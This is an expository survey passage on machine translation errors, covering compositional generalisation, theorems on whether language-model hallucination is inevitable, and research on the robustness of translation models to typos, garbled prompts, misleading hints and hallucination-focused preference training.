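Translation needs a subtler inductive bias than SCAN does. A SCAN word means the same thing in every command, so a network can ignore the surrounding words when interpreting it, but a translator needs them to interpret idioms and ambiguous words. Some facts of language are also arbitrary, so no inductive bias can supply the meaning of an idiom missing from the corpus. This is close to Feldman's point about rare examples. The "sehr" error is different, because the model had evidently learned the right translation of "erleichtert"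 and only needed to keep using it when an irrelevant word changed.

### When new combinations come out right

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, asked whether large networks acquire the right bias without special design. They built artificial tasks by combining a few modules from a larger set, trained ordinary networks on some of the combinations, and tested them on the rest. Larger networks did better on new combinations, as did networks trained on more tasks. The number of training tasks a network needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

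This is probably because learning the rule takes a much smaller network than memorising every case. With 32 modules taken six at a time, there are 906,192 combinations. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can approximate the general rule as closely as desired with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The general solution therefore becomes simpler relative to memorising as tasks get bigger. Experiments suggest that training tends to find simple solutions, but it is not known whether it is guaranteed to find this one.

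It also matters which combinations appear in training. Suppose modules A and B occur only with each other, and so do C and D. Nothing in the data then determines what A does with C. Redhardt and colleagues proved this by constructing different rules that produce identical training data. "Daxy" was in much the same position, since it only ever followed "I am". In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, performance also fell when some modules were rare, but not when a few were very common.

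Uselis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for vision models that had to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape. More images of the same combinations didn't help the models with new combinations, but a greater variety of combinations did. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations. If the network represents a red square as the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "square", examples of 20 well-chosen combinations are enough for it to get the other 80 right. Networks developed such representations only when the training data were very diverse. Large pretrained models partly had them, and did better than chance on new combinations but still made mistakes.

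These guarantees are for artificial tasks with known parts, and less is known about language. According to *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026), it is still uncertain whether Transformers can handle new sentence structures, and it is too early to blame the architecture because most of the negative evidence comes from COGS and its variants. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) gives conditions under which a combination of several models performs a combined task correctly, even on longer inputs. But each model must already handle that length, and the theory doesn't show that trained Transformers do.

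### What more data can and can't cure

If a model fails because its corpus happened to contain too few examples of something, a larger corpus will help. In Chen and colleagues' theorem, the share of outputs to which a model assigns far too little probability shrinks as the number of training examples grows. For simple classes of model, doubling the data roughly halves that share. This agrees with the English–Dutch experiments, in which models trained on more data were more consistent.

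But extra data help only if they contain something new. In Weber and colleagues' task, a million times as many examples of 5 to 10 symbols would still include none with 11. Lake and Baroni found that 1,000 copies of "I am daxy" worked no better than 100, while 32 different commands containing "jump" solved most of the problem with that word.

Wrong pairs in the corpus are harder to fix. Likelihood training ideally produces a model that reproduces the distribution of its training data, including the mistakes. If 3% of the translations of a phrase are wrong, a perfect learner with unlimited data will give the wrong ones a total probability of 3%. That does little harm if the decoder picks the most probable output. But if most of the examples in a particular context are wrong, the most probable output will be wrong too, and more data from the same source won't change that.

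A model can also be too weak to represent the right rule. If a model could use only the word "hot" to choose the sense of "spring", it would choose the pool of water in the sentence about John and his wife, however large its corpus was. Chen and colleagues' main theorem assumes this problem doesn't arise. Without that assumption, the error may depend on how closely the best available model can match the data, however many examples there are.

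Finally, training may fail to find a good solution even when one exists. The simplest recurrent networks in the first SCAN study got less than 1.5% of random test commands right and did equally badly on their training commands. More examples would hardly have helped, since the networks couldn't fit the ones they had. Adding attention raised average accuracy to 59.7%.

In less extreme cases, the training procedure determines how much data a model needs. Chen and colleagues analysed a simplified language model that learns from each example once. For some inputs, the correction grows with the length of the text, so the model must learn in small steps to keep training stable. With such small steps, it is very slow to learn inputs that need only small corrections. In the worst case, texts ten times as long require ten times as many examples. The researchers proved that scaling each correction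 by its size removes this dependence on length.

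## Theorems on whether errors are unavoidable

Even when the data leave a model's behaviour open, the right inductive bias can make that behaviour correct. Several papers nevertheless prove that language models must make errors. They don't all prove the same thing, because "inevitable" can have at least three meanings here:

- Every model gets some input wrong.
- Every model makes errors at a certain rate on the inputs it normally receives.
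- Every model makes some errors because of words that should not matter, as with "sehr".

A pocket calculator fails on infinitely many sums because its display is too short for them, but a shopkeeper may never need those sums. A translator that always turned "erleichtert" into "easier" would make many errors, none of which would depend on context.

In this literature, a hallucination is a plausible false statement, such as a wrong date of birth, rather than a translation unrelated to its source.

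### Errors on some input

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) compares a language model with a "ground truth" function that gives the right output for every input. It uses learning theory to show that no language model can learn every computable function, so a model used as a general problem solver must sometimes be wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger version, in which every possible model is wrong on infinitely many inputs for the same ground truth.

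The proof treats a language model as any program that turns one string into another. It lists all such programs and all input strings, then chooses a right answer to input 1 that differs from program 1's output, a right answer to input 2 that differs from the outputs of programs 1 and 2, and so on. Program 50 is therefore wrong on input 50 and every later input.

No architecture or training data can avoid these errors, but the proof defines its ground truth solely to differ from the output of every program on a list. No program can compute that ground truth, because the program would be on the list too. There is no reason to think that German–English translation is uncomputable in this way.

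Suzuki and colleagues also argue that infinitely many errors may not matter, because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. If half of all inputs had one character, a quarter had two, and so on, infinitely many possible inputs would be longer than 20 characters, but they would make up only about one input in a million. They prove that, for any ground truth and any distribution of inputs, a suitable training method can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as desired. The method needs enough training examples, all with acceptable outputs and with inputs from the same distribution as those the model later receives.

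The method is just a lookup table that stores every training pair and returns an empty string for any other input. With enough data, the table covers nearly every likely input.

To fix the amount of data in advance, one must also know how quickly long inputs become rare. Without that knowledge the error probability still falls eventually, but no single number of examples is enough for every distribution. If a share $q$ of inputs is longer than $n$ characters, and the alphabet $\Sigma$ has $|\Sigma|$ characters, the sufficient number of examples is

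$$m=\frac{|\Sigma|^{n+1}}{q}\,\ln\frac{|\Sigma|^{n+1}}{2q}$$

If inputs use 26 letters and a space, and 99% of them are no longer than ten characters, about 2 × 10¹⁹ examples would guarantee an error rate below 2% with a probability of at least 98%. Ten characters is short for a sentence, since even "Ich bin erleichtert" has 19.

No training method can avoid this exponential growth without assuming something about the ground truth. If the training set is too small, then for any method there is some ground truth and some distribution of inputs on which its expected error rate is at least one half. Real models learn from far less data, so they must be relying on regularities in language.

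Suzuki and colleagues conclude that practitioners should blame hallucinations on the data or the algorithm, not on the limits of computation. That seems right, but a lookup table is no evidence that any practical method would make hallucinations negligibly rare.

### Estimating how much the corpus has missed

A theorem about error rates has to account for the missing mass, which is the total probability of everything absent from the training corpus. We can't observe the missing mass directly, but we can estimate it simply, as the share of training examples that occur exactly once. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

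This estimate works because an example removed from the corpus is new to the rest only if it occurred once. The share of examples that occurred once therefore estimates how often a fresh draw would be new to a corpus one example smaller. In the earlier illustration of Feldman's theory, 684 of the 1,000 training examples were the only ones of their kind, so the estimate is that 68.4% of new cases belong to unseen kinds. The true figure is about 68%. With a million training examples, the estimate is within 0.6 percentage points of the missing mass with 99% probability.

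### Calibrated models and arbitrary facts

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, apply this estimate to facts that follow no pattern, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can infer from other people's lunches. They assume conditions favorable to the model, in which every statement in the corpus is true, each document contains at most one such fact, and no prompt is misleading.

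The theorem depends on calibration. If we group all possible statements by the probability that the model gives them, the model is calibrated when each group's total probability matches how often its statements occur in real text. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that how demanding this is depends on how finely we divide the statements. Calibration doesn't require knowledge, since a model that gives every statement the same probability is perfectly calibrated.

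With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\widehat{MF}-\text{Mis}-300\,\frac{|F|}{|H|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of facts in the corpus that occur exactly once, $\text{Mis}$ measures how far the model is from calibration, $|F|$ and $|H|$ are the numbers of true and false statements of this kind, and $n$ is the number of training documents. Suppose that half of the lunch facts in a corpus of a million occur once, and that false statements about lunch outnumber true ones by a million to one. A perfectly calibrated model then hallucinates at least 49% of the time when it writes about lunch.

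A calibrated model must give unseen statements roughly as much probability as they have in real text. By assumption, these statements are all equally likely to be true, so the model can't separate the true ones from the false ones. The false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

In general, the lower bound on the hallucination rate cannot be made much higher. Consider a model that usually repeats a random fact from its corpus, but with probability $\widehat{MF}$ makes up a random new statement. This model is very probably close to calibrated, and its hallucination rate is at most $\widehat{MF}$.

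Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Their theorem does not explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or errors about facts that usually occur several times in a corpus, such as the titles of published papers. Invented references therefore need another explanation, for example that the model is too small to store everything.

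### The "Is it valid?" test

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to errors of any kind. Their idea is that a model which can generate valid text can also recognise it. Let $V$ be the set of valid strings and $E$ the set of plausible but wrong ones, and turn the model into a classifier that accepts a string if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Half of the test items are valid strings, drawn as they occur in real text, and the other half are random members of $E$. Then

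$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates a wrong string, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"). The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration at one point, as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the strings it accepts and how often those strings occur in real text.

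If we ignore leap years, the possible statements about the birthdays of 1,000 people include 1,000 true ones and 364,000 false ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.003. All the people are mentioned equally often, and the corpus happens to cover 800 of them. One model gives each known birthday its true frequency and spreads the remaining 20% of probability evenly over all 365 dates for the other 200 people. A second model repeats only the 800 birthdays it has seen.

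| | Guesses the other 200 birthdays | Only repeats the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's error rate, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ | 10% | 10% |
| Miscalibration, $\delta$ | 0 | 20% |
| Lower bound on generation errors | 19.7% | Below zero |
| Actual generation errors | 19.9% | 0% |

Both classifiers reject the 200 true statements missing from the corpus. These statements are a fifth of the valid half of the test, which gives the 10% error rate.

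The proof counts errors above and below the threshold separately. Each wrong string above the threshold adds at least $1/|E|$ to the generation error rate but only $1/(2|E|)$ to the classifier's error rate, which gives the factor of two. Below the threshold, calibration forces the model to give the strings there about as much total probability as they have in real text. The valid strings among them can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that probability, because each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the rest must go to wrong strings.

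### Does likelihood training lead to calibration?

Kalai and colleagues argue that likelihood training keeps $\delta$ small. Suppose a model gives the accepted strings a total probability of 95%, but they make up only 80% of real text, so $\delta$ is 0.15. Scaling their probabilities down slightly and the others up would lower the expected loss. Some rescaling like this lowers the loss whenever $\delta$ isn't zero, so training that reaches a minimum should have removed the gap.

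The loss in that argument is the expected loss on new text. On the training corpus, the model that only repeats the corpus has the lowest possible loss, and it makes no errors if the corpus contains none. So literally maximizing likelihood on a finite corpus doesn't force any errors. The theorem applies to models that also predict new text well, which is what developers want from training.

A low loss without calibration doesn't force errors either. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise copies an ordinary language model. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time, yet its loss is at most 6.6 bits per document higher than the ordinary model's, which is little for a long document. The model is useless, but it shows that the average fit derived in the previous section doesn't by itself imply a lower bound on errors.

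### Prompts, abstention and short memories

With prompts, the bound becomes

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{\max_c|V_c|}{\min_c|E_c|}-\delta$$

where $V_c$ and $E_c$ are the valid and wrong responses to prompt $c$, and the threshold is one divided by the smallest $|E_c|$. Kalai and colleagues also let the model answer "I don't know". This doesn't rescue a calibrated model, because it gives that answer only as often as the training text does. For arbitrary facts, the error rate is still at least about the share of training examples whose question received an answer exactly once.

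The guarantee is weaker with less training data. If that share is 20% for birthdays, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 18.9% with a billion training examples, but only 7.7% with a million.

Other errors occur because the model is too weak for the task. A trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. Kalai and colleagues consider the beginnings "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", which should continue with "her mind" and "his mind". The model uses only "out of", so it must give "her" the same probability in both cases. If that probability is 0.7, the model is wrong 30% of the time after "She" and 70% of the time after "He". Whatever the probability, the average error rate is 50%, and more data can't change it.

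When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes counting letters harder. DeepSeek-R1, a more capable model that reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond the first stage. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions these cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it wouldn't be calibrated. Later training can also make a language model less calibrated, as happened to GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions.

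"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucinations persist after later training partly because of how developers score models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing never has a lower expected score than admitting uncertainty. The paper proposes telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine, and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

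### Models that produce anything new

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that, under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions about facts, a model can avoid hallucination by giving up calibration only if it never innovates. They define innovating as giving any probability to statements outside the corpus. Suppose at most $K$ statements are true and the corpus leaves out $|U|$ possible statements. If the omitted statements are all equally likely to be true, each is true with probability at most $K/|U|$, so any new statement the model produces is almost certainly false.

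They also bound the rate. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$ (here $\delta$ is just the chance that the bound fails),

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\left(1-\frac{K}{\delta|U|}\right)\times\text{probability of new statements}$$

With 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, we can be 99% certain that at least 90% of the probability a model gives to new statements goes to false ones. A larger corpus doesn't weaken this bound as long as the model keeps producing new statements at the same rate.

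But the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is false whenever the corpus contains a pattern that a model can learn, as when a recurrent network learned SCAN from a small random sample of its commands.

Das and Srivastava tested how well the link holds when the assumptions fail. They trained models that predict each word from the previous one to six words on 2,350 short customer reviews. A human judge and four language models decided whether each new output could be a review. The share of bad outputs closely followed the share of new ones. But such models write a lot of garbled text, and the researchers leave open whether the pattern holds for modern language models. They also suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination without stopping the model from producing new statements.

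### Validity and breadth

Another line of theory studies a language-generation game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024. An opponent chooses a language from a known list, where each language is an infinite set of strings, and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must produce a new string from the same language. For any such list, some algorithm makes only finitely many mistakes, although it may never be able to determine that it has made its last one.

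The original algorithm avoided invalid outputs by generating from smaller and smaller parts of the language, so its outputs could end up covering a vanishing share of it. Other researchers then proved that no algorithm can always generate everything in the language without also producing invalid outputs. These results can seem to suggest that a generator must either hallucinate or become repetitive.

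*Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) gives an algorithm that eventually makes no mistakes and still produces at least one eighth of the language. This fraction is measured by listing the language's strings in order and counting how many of the first $N$ the algorithm produces as $N$ grows. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025), published later that year, raised the fraction to one half. This is the best possible, because the opponent can reveal about half of the strings before the algorithm produces them. The newer algorithm also works with an incomplete corpus. For example, if the opponent only ever reveals 40% of the language, the algorithm still produces at least 20% of it.

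These algorithms are not neural networks and are not trained by maximum likelihood. Translation also needs much less breadth than the game rewards. A translator has to handle many different sources, but it needs only one good translation of each, and always using the same one would make it more consistent.

### How well the assumptions fit translation

The theorems about arbitrary facts fit translation poorly, because the source sentence supplies most of what the output should contain. Kalai and Vempala make this point themselves, and see no clear statistical argument that translation errors must occur, since software that can check a translation against its source could reject the bad ones. But this depends on having such software, and most of the scoring models that Marmonier and colleagues tested failed to rate good translations of idioms consistently above literal ones.

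The theorems do apply to the arbitrary facts a translator needs, such as the meaning of an idiom or the accepted name for a chemical compound. The missing mass is a reasonable guide to how often the corpus lacks such a fact.

The more general bound applies even without arbitrary facts, but it becomes very weak when an output has many parts. Suppose each word of a 20-word sentence has two good translations and five plausible bad ones, and word order doesn't matter. The sentence then has about a million good translations and nearly 8 × 10¹⁶ with at least one bad word. Suppose also that a model gets exactly one word wrong in 10% of its translations, at random, and otherwise chooses evenly among the good ones. The wrong translations used to test the classifier are chosen at random, so about 14 of their 20 words are typically bad. The model assigns zero probability to almost all of these, so the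 classifier correctly rejects them. The lower bound on the error rate is therefore below one in a billion, although the actual rate is 10%. Counting only translations with a single bad word as plausible doesn't help, because the bound then falls below zero.

Mixing sentences of different lengths can also weaken the bound. The version with prompts includes a term that divides the largest number of valid responses to any prompt by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt. If one long sentence has a million good translations and one short sentence has a thousand plausible bad ones, that term is 1,000 and the bound guarantees nothing. Treating groups of similar sentences separately would help with this, but not with the weak test.

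In these theorems, the error rate is the chance that a random sample from the model is wrong, but translation systems have usually decoded by picking a highly probable output instead. This avoids many errors to which the model assigns a low probability. It doesn't help when the model has no information about the answer, as with a birthday absent from its training data, because any date it outputs is almost certainly wrong.

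Finally, current translation systems go through further training that does not necessarily preserve calibration. They could also abstain, for instance by leaving a term in the original language and flagging it, but this is less useful in translation than in question answering because people usually want a complete translation.

### Which kind of inevitability the theorems establish

| Result | What it establishes | Main conditions |
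|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, and the stronger version by Suzuki and colleagues | Errors on some inputs | The worst possible ground truth |
| Kalai and Vempala | A rate of error on arbitrary facts | Calibration and random sampling |
| Kalai and colleagues | A rate of error wherever the model's probabilities don't separate valid from wrong outputs | Calibration, random sampling, and far more wrong outputs than valid ones |
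| Das and Srivastava | A rate of error for any model that produces new statements | No pattern that distinguishes true unseen statements from false ones |
| Kleinberg and Wei | No unavoidable error in the long run, even with some breadth | Unlimited examples and an ideal algorithm |

None of these results shows that errors must depend on irrelevant context. The lower bounds add up errors over all inputs and don't compare the outputs for similar inputs. Suppose a theorem guaranteed errors on 20% of inputs, and the inputs came in pairs that differed by one irrelevant word. A model could satisfy the theorem by being wrong on both members of 20% of the pairs, and then the irrelevant word wouldn't affect whether it was wrong. It could also satisfy the theorem by being wrong on one member of 40% of the pairs. The trigram result does involve context, but the model fails because it can't use a distant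 word that matters.

The bounds for arbitrary facts also assume that nothing in the corpus indicates the right answer to a new question. That assumption can't hold for context-sensitive failures. These are errors on a part of the input whose correct translation is the same in both versions, so a model that translates the part correctly in one version already produces the translation needed in the other.

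## What has made newer models less sensitive to small changes

If no theorem requires an irrelevant word to change a translation, developers can try to reduce this effect through training. Researchers have added errors to the training sentences, split words at random, searched for the most harmful edits, and penalised models for treating near-identical sentences differently. Yet sensitivity, at least to typing errors, fell sharply in models whose developers used none of these methods.

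### Training on sentences with errors

The simplest remedy is to add errors to the source sentences in the training data and keep the correct translations. The likelihood loss stays the same, but training now also raises the probability of "I am relieved" given the misspelt "Ich bin erleichtret".

Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, measured the effect for grammatical mistakes. They took speeches from the European Parliament and put one error into each sentence where they could: a wrong article, a wrong preposition, or a noun wrongly made singular or plural. They then fine-tuned the encoders of four translation models on the sentences with errors. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies on the same sentences without the errors, since extra training on parliamentary speech might help by itself. The table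 shows how many COMET points three of the models lost because of a wrong article when translating from English to Spanish. Their scores on correct text were between 76 and 79.

| Model | Loss before fine-tuning | Loss after fine-tuning on correct sentences | Loss after fine-tuning on damaged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| M2M | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| mBART | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.04 |

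The loss fell from 0.74 to 0.01 for the fourth model, Meta's NLLB, which covers about 200 languages. Training on wrong prepositions was less effective and left up to 0.29 points of loss.

Training on errors barely lowered scores on correct text. M2M scored 77.57 after training on sentences with article errors and 77.39 after training on correct sentences. In one case, mBART scored 0.07 lower after training on noun errors. The noise was mild, however. Peters and Martins cite earlier work in which noisy training data lowered quality on clean text, and they say there is contradictory evidence on whether artificial errors prepare a model for natural ones.

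Issam and colleagues also studied how the encoder handles a wrong word. They trained a simple classifier on each layer's vectors to tell wrong words from right ones. It generally became more accurate over the first half of the layers, so the encoder was making errors easier to detect. Meanwhile, the wrong word's vector moved closer to the one the correct word would have had. The researchers identified the attention heads (separate attention calculations within a layer) that contributed most to this correction, which draws on neighbouring words. Models trained on damaged sentences relied more on these heads.

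### Random splits, worst cases and consistency penalties

Typing errors do particular damage to models that work with subword tokens, because one wrong letter can replace a familiar token with several unfamiliar ones. In tests by Peters and Martins, hitting a neighbouring key raised the average number of tokens per English word from 1.25 to 2.71 for one OPUS model. Taku Kudo proposed a remedy in 2018, which is to split the same word differently each time it comes up in training. The model might see "erleichtert" as "er" plus "leichtert" in one pass and as "erleicht" plus "ert" in the next. On the source side, the loss becomes an average over possible splits $s$ of the sentence $x$:

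$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P(s\mid x)}\big[-\log P(y\mid s;\theta)\big]$$

Kudo meant this to improve translation in general, not just translation of misspelt text. It is less obviously relevant to the "sehr" problem, because "erleichtert" is split into the same tokens whether or not "sehr" is nearby.

Adversarial training looks for the changes that hurt most. A program called Morpheus, which Issam and colleagues used as an extra test, tries different inflections of the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a sentence and keeps those that lower the translation's BLEU score most. Trying out many edits of every training sentence takes a lot of computation, so many methods skip the words and nudge the vectors that represent them. If $e(x)$ stands for those vectors and $\delta$ for a nudge no larger than $\epsilon$, training minimises the worst loss within reach:

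$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\,-\log P(y\mid e(x)+\delta;\theta)$$

The worst change may also alter the meaning. If the search turned "43 Senioren" into "45 Senioren" and the reference still had 43, the model would learn to mistranslate numbers.

All these methods still train on one sentence at a time. A consistency penalty compares two. For a sentence $x$ and a near-copy $x'$, the loss becomes

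$$-\log P(y\mid x;\theta)+\lambda\,D\big(P(\cdot\mid x;\theta)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x';\theta)\big)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence or something similar, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. This is the term that ordinary likelihood training lacks, and it seems made for the "sehr" problem.

But it has two weaknesses. The penalty is zero if the model gives "easier" a probability of 0.9 in both sentences, whether or not that word is right, so the first term is still needed to make the translation correct. The penalty is also tiny when the output switches between two words with similar probabilities. If "relieved" and "easier" have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 in one sentence and the reverse in the other, the output changes but the divergence is only 0.02 nats. If 0.9 and 0.1 are reversed instead, it is 1.76 nats. The penalty therefore mainly discourages large changes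 in probability, but many harmful switches may come from small ones.

A long output makes this worse, because one bad phrase hardly affects a total over the whole text. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore split a summary into segments, match the segments written for the original and altered inputs, and penalise the pairs that differ most in meaning. They also limit how far fine-tuning can move the model's weights. When the input contained typing errors, deletions, synonyms or paraphrases, their models' summaries held up better than those of models trained with a penalty on the whole output. They describe performance on unaltered inputs as "competitive", which could include a small loss. They did not test translation, where an altered input may need a slightly different output, which the penalty would have to allow for.

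### Robustness without special training

While researchers were developing these remedies, translation models changed for other reasons. In a study first posted in 2024, Peters and Martins checked whether the newer ones still needed help. They damaged between 10% and 100% of the words in a standard test set, for example by swapping two neighbouring letters or doubling one. For each model they then fitted a straight line to the drop in COMET score, which gives an estimate of the points lost when every word contains an error. These are the results for English to French:

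| Model | Parameters | Score on clean text | Points lost with swapped letters | Points lost with doubled letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 233 million | 87.7 | 71.0 | 47.4 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 88.1 | 21.8 | 3.6 |
| Tower | 7 billion | 88.8 | 18.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | not disclosed | 88.8 | 4.5 | 1.3 |

On clean text the models score within about a point of each other, so the first column does not predict the others. OPUS is a conventional model trained on one language pair, and Tower is a language model tuned for translation. None of the three open models was trained or designed specifically to be robust.

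Neither a model's size nor the number of languages it covers is enough to explain why newer models are less sensitive to small changes. Peters and Martins also tested two multilingual models of similar size, M2M with 1.2 billion parameters and NLLB with 1.3 billion. M2M did nearly as badly as OPUS, while the NLLB model behaved much like the 3.3-billion-parameter version. Peters and Martins leave the cause open.

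Tokenisation doesn't fully explain the difference in robustness either. With mistyped letters, the number of tokens per English word rose by a factor of 2.2 for OPUS, 1.8 for GPT-3.5 and 1.6 for NLLB. OPUS had the largest increase, as one would expect, but GPT-3.5 was far more robust than NLLB despite a larger increase. Another possible explanation is that the newer models' training text contained more real typing errors, so they were unintentionally trained on noisy text. Testing this would require access to the training data.

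The results also hold for real mistakes, though the differences are smaller. Peters and Martins took social media posts, mostly tweets, that people had corrected, and compared translations of the raw and corrected versions. Errors and slang affected 6.9% of the English words. When translating from English into German, OPUS scored 6.5 points lower on an automatic quality metric for the raw posts than for the corrected ones. The drop was 2.7 points for NLLB, 1.7 for Tower and 1.2 for GPT-3.5.

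Correcting the spelling before translating takes little effort and is an alternative to using a robust model. With a large neural corrector, OPUS gained more than 40 COMET points when at least half the words were misspelled, and no model lost more than 0.11 points on clean text. GPT-3.5, which had little room to improve, got slightly worse with correction. On Reddit posts, correction lowered every model's score by at least a point, since the correctors often changed words that needed no correction.

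### Why tolerating typing errors is not the same as consistency

Better handling of misspelt words is weak evidence that a model will also handle an extra "sehr" better, because a model has to work out what a misspelt word was meant to be, while an extra "sehr" needs no such correction.

The two abilities could even conflict. In Issam and colleagues' analysis, the encoder used other words in the sentence to repair a wrong one. A model that reads "heath" as "health" because the word before it is "occupational" correctly relies on context. But relying on context in much the same way can cause an error, as when "hot" leads a model to translate "spring" as a pool of water, even though "of 1988" shows that it means the season. A model trained to rely more on context might tolerate more typing errors and mistranslate more unusual but correct sentences.

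There are also reasons to expect the two to improve together. Better models should have fewer near-ties between a right word and a wrong one, which would make them harder to disturb with any kind of small change. The English–Dutch models trained on more data were also more consistent across correct sentences. Finding out which effect is stronger would require running both kinds of test on the same models. Peters and Martins reported averages, which can hide volatility.

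### Garbled prompts and paraphrased inputs

The instruction given to a language model is a new source of irrelevant context, since its exact wording shouldn't affect the translation. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) took four instructions from systems in the 2024 WMT competition and added mistakes typical of learners and hurried users, such as "Tranzlate dhiss from". They left the source text unchanged and tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 500 passages in each of three language pairs.

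Spelling mistakes in the instructions did the most damage, while clumsy or casual phrasing did little. The models mainly became worse at following the instructions, more often adding unwanted text or writing in the wrong language, but the translations themselves stayed fairly good. Short instructions were affected least, and for one of them, translation quality showed no relation to the severity of realistic spelling mistakes.

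The choice among the four correct instructions affected the results more than most of the mistakes did. One instruction worked best for EuroLLM and Qwen but made Gemini switch to the wrong language more often. This is closer to volatility than the effect of the misspellings, since all four instructions are reasonable and ask for the same thing, but these results are also averages.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that Qwen and OLMo models were less affected by typing errors in the source text when translating from English than into it. The difference was clearest for low-resource languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Armenian and Georgian. This is probably because a model must be proficient in a language to identify the intended word from a misspelled one.

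Paraphrases of whole inputs are a harder test, and most of the evidence comes from outside translation. Language models failed the metamorphic tests 18% of the time on average, across 36 kinds of change. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an article from the same group, adds that the failure rate reached 80% for some kinds. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular edit. The article also points out that when ordinary software fails a test, someone can find and fix the line of code responsible, but the cause of a language model's failure may be spread over billions of weights.

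### Misleading hints

Some translation systems look up difficult expressions and put the results in the prompt. This helps with idioms, provided the results are right. In *Exposing the Cracks*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wrong results, using 200 examples for each of ten translation directions. For the Finnish idiom "kankkulan kaivoon" ("down the drain"), for example, they gave the models the correct meaning, a literal version ("to Kankkula's well"), a distorted one ("to Kankkula's house") or the opposite ("to good use"). As a control, they also scrambled the correct meaning into "drain the down".

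The scrambled hint worked about as well as the correct one, so odd wording did not disrupt the models. But they followed false hints even when these contradicted the source, and the translations became less faithful the further the hint was from the true meaning. The harm was greatest for low-resource languages. The models' confidence also increased as their accuracy fell.

Qwen3-8B was no better at rejecting bad hints in its thinking mode, where it reasons before answering, and it tended to invent justifications for them. In the running-total experiment, by contrast, reasoning models recovered well from earlier mistakes. One difference is that a model can check a sum for itself, but it has little to check a hint against if it doesn't know the idiom.

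A false hint is not a harmless change, and a human translator with a faulty dictionary might make the same mistake, although "to good use" would often clash with the rest of the sentence. Sun and colleagues tried both new prompts and fine-tuning, and each made the models more resistant to false hints but worse at using true ones. As with idioms, it is hard to make a model ignore only the irrelevant context.

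### Preference training against hallucinations

Preference training raises the probability of the better of two translations relative to the worse. If the worse one is a hallucination, this directly trains the model against hallucinating.

In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) built training data of this kind and fine-tuned language models on it. This reduced hallucinations by an average of 96% across five language pairs while preserving overall quality. Hallucinations also fell by 89% for three target languages that were not in the preference data. This suggests that the models learned something general about staying close to the source, because a model that had only learned to avoid particular bad sentences would not have improved in a new language.

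In Wang and Sennrich's experiment, minimum risk training removed only about a fifth of hallucinations on unfamiliar text. The two results are not directly comparable because the models, languages and test texts differ. The 96% is also a relative reduction, so a model that hallucinated once in 1,000 sentences before the training would do so once in 25,000 afterwards.

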